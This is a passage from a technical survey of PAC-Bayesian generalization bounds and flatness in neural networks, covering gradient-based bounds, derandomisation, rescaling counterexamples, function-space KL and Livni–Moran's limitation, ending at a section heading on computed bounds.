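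*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) proves a bound that replaces the average training loss under noise with the highest training loss within a distance ρ of w. It sets ρ slightly above σ√d so that the ball of radius ρ contains nearly all the noise. The bound motivated a training method that minimises the worst-case loss nearby, but it is looser than a bound that uses the average. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) confirms that the worst-case version should always give the higher complexity. To compare networks, it finds the largest perturbation that leaves the training error at 10% or less, and divides the norm of the parameters by the size of that perturbation.

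### A gradient term from the Poincaré inequality

Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2025), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, measure flatness by the gradient of the loss instead of its curvature. Their main tool is the Poincaré inequality. A distribution Q satisfies it with constant c if, for every sufficiently smooth function f,

Var_Q f(h) ≤ c · E_Q ‖∇f(h)‖².

When Q satisfies a Poincaré inequality, the variance of a function f under Q is at most a constant times the expected squared norm of its gradient. So f varies little under Q if its slope is small wherever Q puts its probability. For Q = N(w, σ²I), the constant is σ² in any dimension, and the inequality is an equality when f is linear.

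The theorem also needs an assumption about the data. Let m(z) be the average loss of Q on example z. Q is *quadratically self-bounded* with constant C if the mean of m(z)² over new examples is at most C times the mean of m(z), which is R(Q). Any loss between 0 and C satisfies this, but the smallest valid C can be much lower than the loss's range when the loss is spread over many examples instead of concentrated on a few. If m(z) is 0.03 on every example, C can be 0.03. If m(z) is 1 on 3% of examples and 0 on the rest, the risk is the same but C must be at least 1.

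Fix β between 0 and 2/C. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every sample size n and every Q that satisfies both conditions,

R(Q) ≤ [ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(βn) ] / (1 − βC/2) + β/(2 − βC) · c · E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where the last average runs over both new examples and draws from Q.

The proof starts from a bound in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* that holds for any non-negative loss. Its last term is β/2 times the second moment of the loss, (β/2)·E ℓ². (That bound uses the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 instead of Hoeffding's lemma.) For each example, the second moment under Q is the variance of the loss plus the square of its mean, m(z)². The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance by c times the squared gradient, and self-boundedness bounds the average of m(z)² by C·R(Q). Moving the R(Q) term to the left side and dividing by 1 − βC/2 gives the theorem.

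With β = 1/C, the bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ 2R̂(Q) + 2C(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n + (c/C)·E‖∇ℓ‖².

If the training loss and the gradients are near zero, the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The same rate is possible without flatness. For a loss between 0 and 1, ℓ² is at most ℓ, so the second moment is at most R(Q) and the same algebra gives 2R̂(Q) + 2(KL + ln(1/δ))/n, with no gradient term. The theorem improves on this only when C is below 1 and the gradients are small enough. Suppose R̂(Q) = 0.03 and KL/n = 0.1, as in the earlier comparison of bounds, and ignore ln(1/δ). The bound without the gradient term is 0.26, while the theorem with C = 0.5 gives 0.16 plus 2σ²·E‖∇ℓ‖². The inverted kl form, the best general-purpose bound, gives 0.17, so the theorem would improve on it slightly at a very flat minimum.

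Haddouche and colleagues estimated C for a small convolutional network during training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (images of clothing). They used a posterior of width σ = 0.0001 and a bounded version of log loss, drew ten networks at a time, and measured the losses on batches of 512 test images. On both data sets, C fell from about 0.55 before training to about 0.45. They conclude that the assumption suits neural networks. But C was already close to its final value before training, so it depends at least as much on the architecture and the loss as on the minimum that training finds.

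The experiment tests the assumption but does not measure the size of the bound, and such a narrow posterior would have a large KL. The network has about 7,800 weights. With a prior a thousand times wider than the posterior, each weight would add 6.4 nats to the KL, for a total of about 50,000 nats. With 60,000 training images and C = 0.45, the KL term alone would be about 0.75.

The gradient term also averages over new examples, so nobody can compute it from the training set. Haddouche and colleagues prove a second version that uses training-set gradients, but it requires the gradient to change at a limited rate and its squared norm to be self-bounded too. It still requires assumed values for constants that depend on the unknown data distribution.

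An earlier theorem, in Yang, Sun and Roy's *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019), uses no gradients and measures flatness by whether draws from Q agree. For a 0–1 loss, the measure is the average over training examples of m(z) − (1 − h²)m(z)², where m(z) is the fraction of draws that misclassify z and h is a constant between 0 and 1. If all draws make the same training errors, m(z) is always 0 or 1 and the measure falls to h²R̂(Q). The bound adds a multiple of this measure to R̂(Q) and has a KL term of order 1/n. However, it multiplies KL/n by more than 96 whatever the settings, so with 60,000 examples it is vacuous once the KL passes about 625 nats.

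### Gibbs posteriors and the log-Sobolev inequality

The Poincaré result leaves the KL as it was. For a Gibbs posterior, proportional to P·exp(−γR̂), Haddouche and colleagues show that a gradient term controls the KL as well. They use the log-Sobolev inequality, a stronger relative of the Poincaré inequality that limits the entropy of f² instead of the variance of f:

E_P[ f² ln( f²/E_P f² ) ] ≤ c_LS · E_P ‖∇f‖².

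A Gaussian prior of width s satisfies it with c_LS = 2s². Choose f = √(Q/P). The left side is then exactly KL(Q‖P), and the gradient of f is −(γ/2)·f·∇R̂, so

KL(Q‖P) ≤ (γ²c_LS/4) · E_Q ‖∇R̂‖².

For a loss between 0 and 1, substituting this into the 1/n bound above gives

R(Q) ≤ 2R̂(Q) + (γ²c_LS/(2n)) · E_Q ‖∇R̂‖² + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

The right side of the bound has no KL term and no explicit dependence on dimension. If the Gibbs posterior is concentrated where the training loss is low and nearly flat, its risk is low.

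For a quadratic loss, we can calculate how much this step overestimates the KL. Suppose the loss has curvature h along an axis and its minimum is at the prior's centre, and let a = γhs². The exact KL along that axis is the width term calculated earlier, ½[ln(1 + a) − a/(1 + a)], and the log-Sobolev upper limit is a²/(2(1 + a)). The table uses s = 1 and γ = 5,000.

| Curvature h | Exact KL in nats | Log-Sobolev limit in nats |
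|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000006 | 0.000012 |

The limit on the KL is within about a factor of two of the exact value in flat directions. In sharp directions, the limit grows in proportion to the curvature while the exact KL grows only logarithmically, so a few dozen sharp directions can make the gradient bound vacuous when the original bound is not. The result also applies only to the exact Gibbs posterior, which is hard to sample from for a large network.

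### From the Gibbs predictor to a single network

Derandomisation is easy if the loss is convex in the parameters, because Jensen's inequality gives R(w) ≤ R(Q) when w is the mean of Q. A bound on the Gibbs predictor then also covers the fixed predictor. The expected sharpness stays in the bound, and for a fixed σ it need not shrink as n grows. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so adding noise to them could lower the risk. The worst-case theorem in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* assumes that it does not. According to the paper, this assumption is expected to hold for a trained solution but not for every w.

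A more common approach uses the *margin*, the score a classifier gives the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. Let R̂_γ(w) be the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), by Neyshabur and colleagues, requires that at least half of the noise draws move every score by less than γ/4, on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the fixed network satisfies

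R(w) ≤ R̂_γ(w) + 4√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The proof keeps only the draws that meet the condition, which change each margin by less than γ/2. So if the fixed network misclassifies an example, each of these draws has a margin below γ/2 on it. If a draw has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the fixed network's margin on that example is below γ. An ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound at margin γ/2 connects the draws' expected loss on new examples to their loss on the training set. If the weights and the margin stay fixed, every term in the resulting bound except R̂_γ(w) vanishes as n grows.

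The guarantee must hold on every possible input, so the proof multiplies the *spectral norms* of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the product as the network's global Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly the output can respond to the input. The permitted σ is inversely proportional to this product, and the KL grows with 1/σ². Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 give a product of 1,024, so the KL is about a million times larger than with spectral norms of 1. The product measures worst-case robustness over all inputs, which can be far lower than robustness on actual data.

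Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, avoid this product by allowing a few draws to change the margin too much. They assume that, for all weights and inputs, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights has length at most G and the second derivatives are bounded. Gaussian noise then rarely changes the output by much more than σG, plus a smaller curvature effect. The bound on the fixed network is R̂_γ(w) plus a term proportional to KL/n and a residual that falls exponentially as the margin grows.

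Their KL term has an explicit measure of flatness. For prior width σ it contains

Σ ln( max(Hⱼⱼ, 1/σ²)·σ² ) + ‖w − w₀‖²/σ²,

where Hⱼⱼ is the curvature of the training loss along weight j. A weight with curvature below 1/σ² adds nothing to the sum. If each weight has its own prior width, a weight that training hardly moved can have a narrow prior and tolerate high curvature, while one that moved far needs a wide prior and therefore a flat direction. The user must still choose these widths without seeing the data. Banerjee and colleagues extend the result to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. For any given input, such a network acts as a linear one with some connections removed, at the price of a larger required margin.

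The residual shrinks as n grows only if σ also shrinks, and a smaller σ raises the KL divergence. The exponential in the theorem has a constant factor above 8, so the margin must be at least 3.6 times σG to bring the residual below 0.01.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace the margin argument with an identity. If w is the mean of Q, then

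R(w) − R̂(w) = [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + Ω,

where Ω = [R(w) − R(Q)] − [R̂(w) − R̂(Q)].

The difference R(w) − R(Q) is a *Jensen gap*, the loss at the average parameters minus the average loss. Ω is therefore the difference between the population and training versions of this gap, and it is exactly the term added by replacing the Gibbs predictor with its mean.

For a nearly quadratic loss, Ω is about σ²/2 times the amount by which the trace of the training Hessian exceeds that of the population Hessian. If noise raises the loss equally on training and new data, Ω is zero, however large the increase, but the convex argument leaves the whole increase in the bound.

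To bound Ω for all networks of interest at once, Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume that the loss and the network are smooth, that w lies within a radius fixed in advance, and that the Jensen gap is at most a constant times σ². The extra terms are then proportional to σ/√n and σ²/√n, so they vanish as n grows. The σ/√n term contains measures of flatness computed on the training set from the first and second derivatives of the network's scores. Unlike R̂_γ, the training loss in this bound can be the one that the optimiser minimises. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks.

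Haddouche and colleagues replace the KL with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q. This distance is finite even when Q is a single point, so the bound needs no derandomisation. Their bound assumes a parameter space of limited diameter and includes the difference between the population and training gradients. They say it is unclear whether the bound goes to zero with more data.

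### Flatness bounds for stochastic gradient descent

The theorems so far apply to any learning procedure. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. They bound the generalisation gap averaged over training sets, so the result does not certify one particular network. For a loss between 0 and 1, the starting point is

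average gap ≤ √( I(W; S) / (2n) ),

where I(W; S) is the mutual information between the final weights and the training set. This is the expected KL under Catoni's ideal prior, so the inequality resembles McAllester's bound with the best possible P.

For SGD the mutual information can be infinite, since exact real-valued weights can encode the whole training set. Earlier proofs therefore added imaginary Gaussian noise to the weights. More noise lowers the information, but the bound must then include the noise's effect on the loss. Peng and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one such bound grew as the batch size fell, even though the true generalization gap shrank.

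Their own proof also shifts the final weights, again only in the analysis, by an amount that may depend on the training data and the entire training run. In flat directions, the shift almost completely cancels the deviation of one run's weights from the average over many runs, because moving there hardly changes the loss. It cancels less in sharp directions. Deviations along flat directions therefore add little to the bound, which is small when repeated runs differ mainly in those directions.

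In experiments with six ResNet-18 networks per setting, the new bound followed the true gap as batch size and learning rate changed, and exceeded it by only a few per cent. Most of the bound's numerical value comes from the term for the shift, which compares the change in training loss with the change in population loss. Peng and colleagues estimated the population quantities in this term from validation data. Validation data can also measure the gap directly, so the close match is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Peng and colleagues call the reliance on population gradients the bound's major limitation, and note that it rules out self-certified training. The theorem also assumes three continuous derivatives, which a ResNet with the usual ReLU units lacks.

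### An unsound proof

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) propose a sharpness measure that does not depend on the network's parametrisation, S = tr(G⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian of the training loss and G is the Fisher information matrix. They present a PAC-Bayesian bound in terms of S, but the proof fails.

The error is in the KL between two Gaussians. The width part of this KL is (d/2)(x − 1 − ln x), where x = σ²/s². The proof replaces x − 1 − ln x with x, stating that x − 1 − ln x ≤ x for all positive x. This requires ln x ≥ −1, which is false when x is below 1/e, meaning that the posterior is less than about 61% as wide as the prior. If the posterior is one hundredth as wide as the prior, the width part is 4.1 nats per weight, but the false inequality bounds it by 0.00005. For a million weights, the false bound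 is 50 nats, while the correct value is 4.1 million.

This error removes the penalty for a narrow posterior, so the later steps are wrong too. The resulting upper bound always increases with σ, so it is lowest for a point mass, yet the proof sets its derivative to zero and obtains a positive optimal width. The final formula has S in the denominator, so a sharper minimum would have a smaller bound, the opposite of the stated conclusion. The proof also applies the curvature of the training loss to the test loss without justification. A later corollary, meant to hold under weaker assumptions about SGD's noise, repeats the KL error.

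The paper's theorem that SGD tends toward minima with low S has a separate flaw. Its probability density for the weights after long training solves the paper's own equation only if G is twice the identity matrix.

The lemma that S does not depend on the parametrisation still holds if G is invertible. G is not invertible in a ReLU network, because scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor changes no prediction, so G is zero along that direction. The measurements are also still valid, but on MNIST S was between 485 and 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace at every batch size. The two were nearly proportional, so those runs cannot show that S predicts test accuracy better than the trace.

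A sound bound could still include S. If the posterior has covariance σ²G⁻¹, the expected sharpness is (σ²/2)·S in the quadratic approximation. The KL term then contains log det G, which S does not control, so a low S alone would not guarantee a small bound.

### Flatness is sufficient under conditions, but not necessary

The valid theorems all require more than flatness. The posterior must stay close enough to the prior and, depending on the theorem, the loss must be smooth, the margins must be large, or the posterior must be an exact Gibbs distribution. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows how bounds that rely on flatness alone can fail. It discusses *minima stability* bounds, which are meant to bound the risk of all the minima where SGD with large steps can settle, using the fact that these minima must be fairly flat. In the paper's setting, the correct output depends on only a few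 directions of the input. Any bound that covers every minimum with a Hessian trace below some limit is then vacuous once that limit is large enough.

The theorems give only upper bounds on error, so none of them implies that a sharp minimum generalises badly. If a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01 bounds its error rate by 2.5%, whatever the curvature at its weights. The Occam bound does not require flatness either. A network with a short enough description can have a tight bound even if changing any one of its weights would ruin its predictions.

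## Counterexamples: rescaled weights, bad flat minima and unlearnable bounds

In a ReLU network, one can make a good minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any predictions. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against the claim that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. One counterexample refutes a claim about all networks, but it doesn't show how often the claim fails in networks that people train.

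### Rescaling a ReLU network

The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0). For any κ > 0, replacing the weights (w₁, w₂) with (κw₁, w₂/κ) multiplies the hidden unit's output by κ and divides its outgoing weight by κ, so f stays the same for every input.

Rescaling does change the curvature. Suppose w₁ is positive, the loss is ½(f − y)², and f fits the training data exactly. The trace of the Hessian is then m(w₁² + w₂²), where m is the average of max(x, 0)² over the training inputs. If w₁, w₂ and m are all 1, the trace is 2. Rescaling with κ = 10 changes the weights to 10 and 0.1, which raises the trace to 100.01.

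Dinh and colleagues proved that this problem affects most of the usual measures of flatness. In deeper networks, rescaling whole layers can make many curvatures arbitrarily large at once, so looking at the whole spectrum instead of the largest eigenvalue doesn't help. The highest loss within a distance ε of the weights is just as easy to manipulate. If the first layer is shrunk until its length is ε, the neighbourhood includes a network whose first layer is zero, which gives the same output for every input. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure is the size of the connected low-loss region. This region has infinite volume for every minimum with non-zero layers, so all of these minima count as equally flat. The only measure that Dinh and colleagues could not manipulate by rescaling was the highest loss within a random subspace around the weights.

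They also considered changes of coordinates. *Weight normalisation*, a common training technique, writes a weight vector as a length multiplied by v/‖v‖. The length of v has no effect on the function, but scaling v up or down can make the minimum as flat or as sharp as one likes. They concluded that a claim about flatness has no clear meaning without a specified parametrisation.

Rescaling also affects the KL. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, take the one-unit network with a prior N(0, s²I) and a posterior centred at the weights, whose width for each weight equals the size of that weight. Rescaling every draw from this posterior gives

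KL = κ²w₁²/s² + w₂²/(κ²s²) − 1 − ln(|w₁w₂|/s²),

which grows like κ²w₁²/s². With w₁, w₂ and s all equal to 1, the KL is 1 nat at κ = 1, 99 nats at κ = 10 and 9,999 nats at κ = 100. In the last case McAllester's bound is vacuous for any sample of fewer than 5,000 examples, although the Gibbs predictor has only two weights and predicts exactly as it did at 1 nat.

### Why the theorems survive

The bound for the rescaled network is loose but still holds. The counterexample refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly, which no PAC-Bayesian theorem implies.

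Rescaling is less effective at making a bad network look good. In the one-unit example, rescaling cannot reduce the trace below 2m|w₁w₂|, its value when the two weights have equal size. This minimum depends only on the function and the data. The infinite volumes are also harmless, because the bound measures a region by its prior probability. A Gaussian prior gives almost no probability to the very large weights that make up most of such a region.

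A change of coordinates leaves the KL unchanged if it is applied to both P and Q. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the problem arose when later work replaced the KL in the original argument for flat minima with flatness, which depends on the coordinates. Rescaling a trained network, however, moves Q but not P, so the KL over weights does change.

### Flatness measures that ignore scale

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, trace the problem to a prior that has the same width for every weight. They let each layer have its own. Let layer l have weight matrix Wₗ, and let Hₗ be the part of the Hessian's trace that belongs to that layer. If P and Q share the width σₗ there, the width part of the KL is zero, and the layer adds

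½Hₗσₗ² + ‖Wₗ‖²/(2λσₗ²)

to the bound for a fixed λ. The best σₗ² is ‖Wₗ‖/√(λHₗ), and substituting it leaves ‖Wₗ‖·√(Hₗ/λ). The sum of ‖Wₗ‖√Hₗ over the layers is therefore a measure of sharpness that already includes the distance from the prior's centre. In the one-unit network each of the two layers contributes √m·|w₁w₂|, and κ cancels.

Tsuzuku and colleagues account for choosing the prior's widths after training by spreading a uniform distribution over all positive floating-point numbers. This adds about 22 nats per layer at 32 bits, which is negligible. But scaling one hidden unit up and another down still inflates the layer-wise measure, because it makes the weight matrices on both sides large. It also inflates the product of spectral norms in the margin bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

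Their final measure therefore has a separate width factor for every row and column of each matrix. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs 2,000 factors, which contribute about 43,000 nats. With 60,000 examples, that alone would add 0.6 to McAllester's bound. A coarser grid of widths would reduce this, but as it stands the measure is better suited to ranking networks than to certifying them. In one set of image classifiers trained on partly random labels, it correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the Hessian's trace.

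### Measuring the KL between functions

A more direct remedy is to state the bound for distributions over functions instead of weights. The PAC-Bayesian theorems allow this because they apply to distributions over any set of predictors. If we draw weights from Q and keep only the function they compute, we get a distribution over functions, and we can do the same for P. By the *data-processing inequality*, applying the same map to two distributions never increases the KL between them. The KL over functions is therefore at most the KL over weights, and we can use the smaller value in the bound.

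In the one-unit network, the function depends only on the product w₁w₂ and the sign of w₁. All the rescaled posteriors give the same distribution over functions, so the KL over functions is at most 1 nat for every κ, even when the KL over weights is 9,999.

(This inequality holds for the KL and its close relatives but not for every measure of distance. The Wasserstein distance, which Haddouche and colleagues used to avoid derandomisation, can grow. Rouchouse and colleagues give the example of the weights (3, 3) and (0, 0), which are 6 apart as weights but 11 apart when described by their product and signs.)

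Nobody knows how to compute the KL over functions for a realistic network. A product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and in a larger network the products along different paths share weights, so they are not independent. Rouchouse and colleagues instead compute the smallest KL over weights that rescaling can achieve, which is easier. The bound needs no extra term for this, because the rescaled Q is another posterior with the same predictions.

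The method assigns each hidden unit a factor κ that multiplies its incoming weights and divides its outgoing ones. Suppose the unit has a incoming and b outgoing weights, and let I and O be the sums of their average squared values under Q. The part of the KL that depends on κ is

½( κ²I/s² + O/(κ²s²) ) − (a − b) ln κ.

When a = b, the best κ is (O/I)^(1/4), which makes the two sums equal. Otherwise the best κ² solves a quadratic equation. The best factor for one unit depends on the factors of its neighbours, so the algorithm updates all the odd layers, then all the even ones, and repeats. The KL is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors, so the updates converge to the single best combination. The proof assumes a Gaussian prior centred at zero with independent weights.

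Rouchouse and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images, and on a convolutional network with about 5.2 million parameters for CIFAR-10. Rescaling typically reduced the KL by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two, and it made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. The two factors are consistent because McAllester's complexity term grows with the square root of the KL.

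Part of this gain may come from a poor choice of prior. In the MNIST experiments the prior had width 1 and the posterior width 0.03, which adds about 3 nats per weight to the KL divergence. A hidden unit in the first layer has 784 incoming weights and, in the smaller networks, far fewer outgoing ones. Scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones therefore moves hundreds of posterior widths closer to the prior's and only a few further away. Choosing a smaller prior width from a grid fixed in advance would probably achieve much of the same reduction while adding only a few nats to the bound. In the CIFAR-10 experiments both widths were drawn at random from a range, so the typical improvement there need not match the improvement at the best pair of widths.

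Rescaling is also only one of the symmetries that leave a network's function unchanged. The KL optimised over rescalings is an upper bound on the KL over functions, and the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### The cost of a function and the cost of its weights

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, give an exact expression for what the data-processing inequality leaves out. Group all the weight settings that compute the same function k. Let π_P(k) and π_Q(k) be the probabilities of that group under P and Q, and let P(·|k) and Q(·|k) be the distributions within it. Then

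KL(Q‖P) = KL(π_Q‖π_P) + E[ KL( Q(·|k) ‖ P(·|k) ) ],

where the average runs over functions k drawn from π_Q. The first part is the cost of choosing a behaviour, and the second is the cost of choosing among weights that behave identically. Only the first can affect the risk.

Their worked example has four weight settings and two functions, A and B.

| Setting | Function | P | Q | Q after spreading |
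|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

The prior gives A and B equal probability, while Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4. This difference adds 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020 nats, to the KL divergence. Within each pair of equivalent settings, Q puts all its probability on one, while the prior makes both equally likely. This adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The total is 0.713 nats, and 97% of it comes from choosing between settings that make the same predictions. The posterior in the last column spreads Q's probability over equivalent settings in the prior's proportions. It makes the same predictions as Q, but its KL is only 0.020 nats.

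Honavar and colleagues prove that this kind of spreading always gives the smallest KL among posteriors with the same distribution over functions. The argument for wide posteriors holds most clearly here, because the extra width doesn't increase training error. The rescaled one-unit network is at the opposite extreme, since at κ = 100 at least 9,998 of its 9,999 nats come from choosing among equivalent weights.

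Reordering the hidden units also gives equivalent weights. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function, so h units have h! equivalent orders. Concentrating the posterior Q on one order instead of spreading it over all of them adds up to ln(h!) nats to the KL, which is 15 for 10 units, 364 for 100 and about 5,900 for 1,000. Even 5,900 nats is small next to the rest of the KL, since a layer of 784 by 1,000 weights at 3 nats per weight contributes 2.4 million, about 400 times as much. Spreading Q also achieves the full reduction only if the prior is unchanged by reordering the units. If the prior is centred at the random initial weights and training stays close to them, the reordered copies lie far from the centre, and spreading Q over them reduces the KL by almost nothing.

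The decomposition is the chain rule for KL applied to functions, and Honavar and colleagues present it as an interpretation of the classical bound, not a new inequality. They leave estimating its second part for modern networks to future work. Two networks that disagree on even a tiny fraction of inputs count as different functions, although they are nearly interchangeable for a bound on the risk. The decomposition also does not show that functions with many equivalent weight settings generalise better.

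### The flattest minimum can be the worst one

Flat networks that fail on new data are more serious counterexamples than sharp networks that succeed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found such flat networks in a simple problem. Each input has d coordinates, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They studied two-layer ReLU networks that fit the training data exactly and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

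Without bias terms, all the flattest networks generalise. Once n is somewhat larger than d, their expected squared error is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that a small trace limits the size of the weights.

This is no longer true when the hidden layer has bias terms. For the loss ½(f − y)², the trace is the average over training examples of the squared length of the gradient of f. On one example, let unit j have output aⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ. Each active unit adds aⱼ² + vⱼ²(d + 1), which is at least 2√(d + 1)·|aⱼvⱼ|. The products aⱼvⱼ sum to the label, +1 or −1, so the total is at least 2√(d + 1). A network reaches this minimum if exactly one unit is active on each training example and that unit has aⱼ² = √(d + 1).

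A network can do this by memorising the training examples. Every input is a corner of a cube, and a unit with a bias can separate one corner from all the others. A network with one such unit for each training example fits the data and has the smallest possible trace, but it outputs zero for every input outside the training set. If an output of zero counts as an error, its error rate is 1 − n/2^d, which is almost 100% for d = 30 and n = 100. A network with four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two coordinates, has the same trace and makes no errors.

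The memorising network is much farther from the prior's centre than the four-unit network, because cutting off a single corner takes sizeable weights on all 30 coordinates and a very large bias. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the distance part of the KL is 34 nats for the four-unit network and about 57,000 nats for the memorising one. The counterexample refutes the claim that flatness alone guarantees generalisation, but a PAC-Bayesian bound would not certify that the memorising network generalises.

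Wen and colleagues also trained such networks one example at a time with sharpness-aware minimisation, which minimises the highest loss near the current parameters. Two of their architectures normalise the hidden units' outputs. One uses simplified batch normalisation, which works over the training examples, and the other uses simplified layer normalisation, which works over the units.

| Architecture | All the flattest minima generalise | Sharpness-aware training generalised |
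|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The second row shows that training can end at a bad flat minimum, at least in this artificial problem. In the last row, some of the flattest minima are bad, but training avoided them, so something besides flatness must have influenced the outcome.

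*Flatness and Generalization* replies that the counterexample depends on inputs with discrete coordinates. For Gaussian inputs, it presents a theorem that networks whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalise, if the labels have little noise and the network can approximate the target well. It also states that Gaussian inputs are unlikely to all be corners of their own convex hull, and that the theorem extends to networks with biases.

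These last two statements are wrong in high dimensions. With d = 1,000, an input has a squared length of about 1,000, while its inner product with another input has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 32. A unit that fires when the inner product with one training input exceeds 500 fires on that input and on practically no other. A network with one such unit for each example again has the minimum trace and outputs zero for nearly all new inputs. Without biases, the same construction works when n is at most d, because one can then solve linear equations for weights that make each unit fire on only one example. The theorem can therefore hold only for networks without biases and with n greater than d. The counterexample of Wen and colleagues does not depend on discrete inputs, although their experiments cover only those.

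### A learnable problem without a useful bound

The remaining counterexample concerns PAC-Bayesian bounds themselves. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) considers one of the easiest learning problems, labelling numbers by whether they exceed an unknown threshold. A learner can use the smallest positive example as its threshold, and it then errs only on new inputs between the true threshold and that example. If this interval had probability above ε, the chance that none of the n training examples fell in it would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 examples, the error rate is therefore at most about 0.5% with probability at least 99% (δ = 0.01).

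Livni and Moran prove that no PAC-Bayesian bound of the usual kind can give such a guarantee for all distributions. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) states a precise version. Fix a sample size and any number N, and let the inputs come from a large enough finite set of ordered points. For every learning rule there is then a distribution, with labels that some threshold fits perfectly, for which, with probability at least 1/16, KL(Q‖P) exceeds N, the error rate of Q exceeds 1/4, or both.

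This holds for every prior and, as *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) points out, even for one that depends on the data distribution. A better choice of P therefore would not remove the difficulty. The learner has to place Q in the gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive example without access to the distribution. For any rule it uses, some distribution makes the resulting posteriors differ so much between samples that no single prior is close to most of them.

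The NeurIPS meta-review of Livni and Moran's paper (2020) objected that the bound they analysed was far from the tightest. They replied that Seeger's sharper bound can fail too. Their theorem concerns the KL itself, so any bound that grows without limit as KL/n grows has the same problem.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* uses this result to show that a class of predictors can have a learning rule with controlled KL for every distribution only if its *Littlestone dimension* is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner who must predict labels one at a time. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line, and so also for neural networks with real-valued inputs and biases, which can represent every threshold. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) proves a related lower bound on the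 KL term for gradient descent on convex problems, even with Catoni's ideal prior.

One way around the problem is to change what the prior may depend on. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* uses a setting in which 2n examples come in n pairs and a coin flip decides which member of each pair the learner gets. The prior may depend on all 2n examples but not on the coin flips. Thresholds can label any 2n points in at most 2n + 1 ways, so a uniform prior over these labellings keeps the KL to at most ln(2n + 1), or about 7.6 nats for 1,000 training examples. This also works for any class with finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way.

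On a computer, the original problem is much milder. If inputs and thresholds are 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2^64 thresholds, and a uniform prior over them keeps the KL below 45 nats for every learner and every distribution. With 10,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.01, the kl form then bounds the error rate by about 0.5%. The direct argument gives 0.05%, so the PAC-Bayesian bound is ten times looser but far from vacuous. To push the KL higher, the adversary has to distinguish inputs more finely. There is no evidence that this effect is why bounds for trained networks are loose.

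## Computed bounds for networks with Gaussian noise on the weights

A computed bound is an upper limit, such as 16.1%, on the error rate of one trained predictor. Researchers fix P, train Q, measure R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), and put both into an inequality such as the kl form. The bound holds with a stated probability, which applies to the whole procedure.

When P and Q are Gaussian, the formula given earlier gives the KL. The difficult part is finding a Q that is wide enough to have a low KL but whose networks still classify the training data well.

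### Testing one weight at a time

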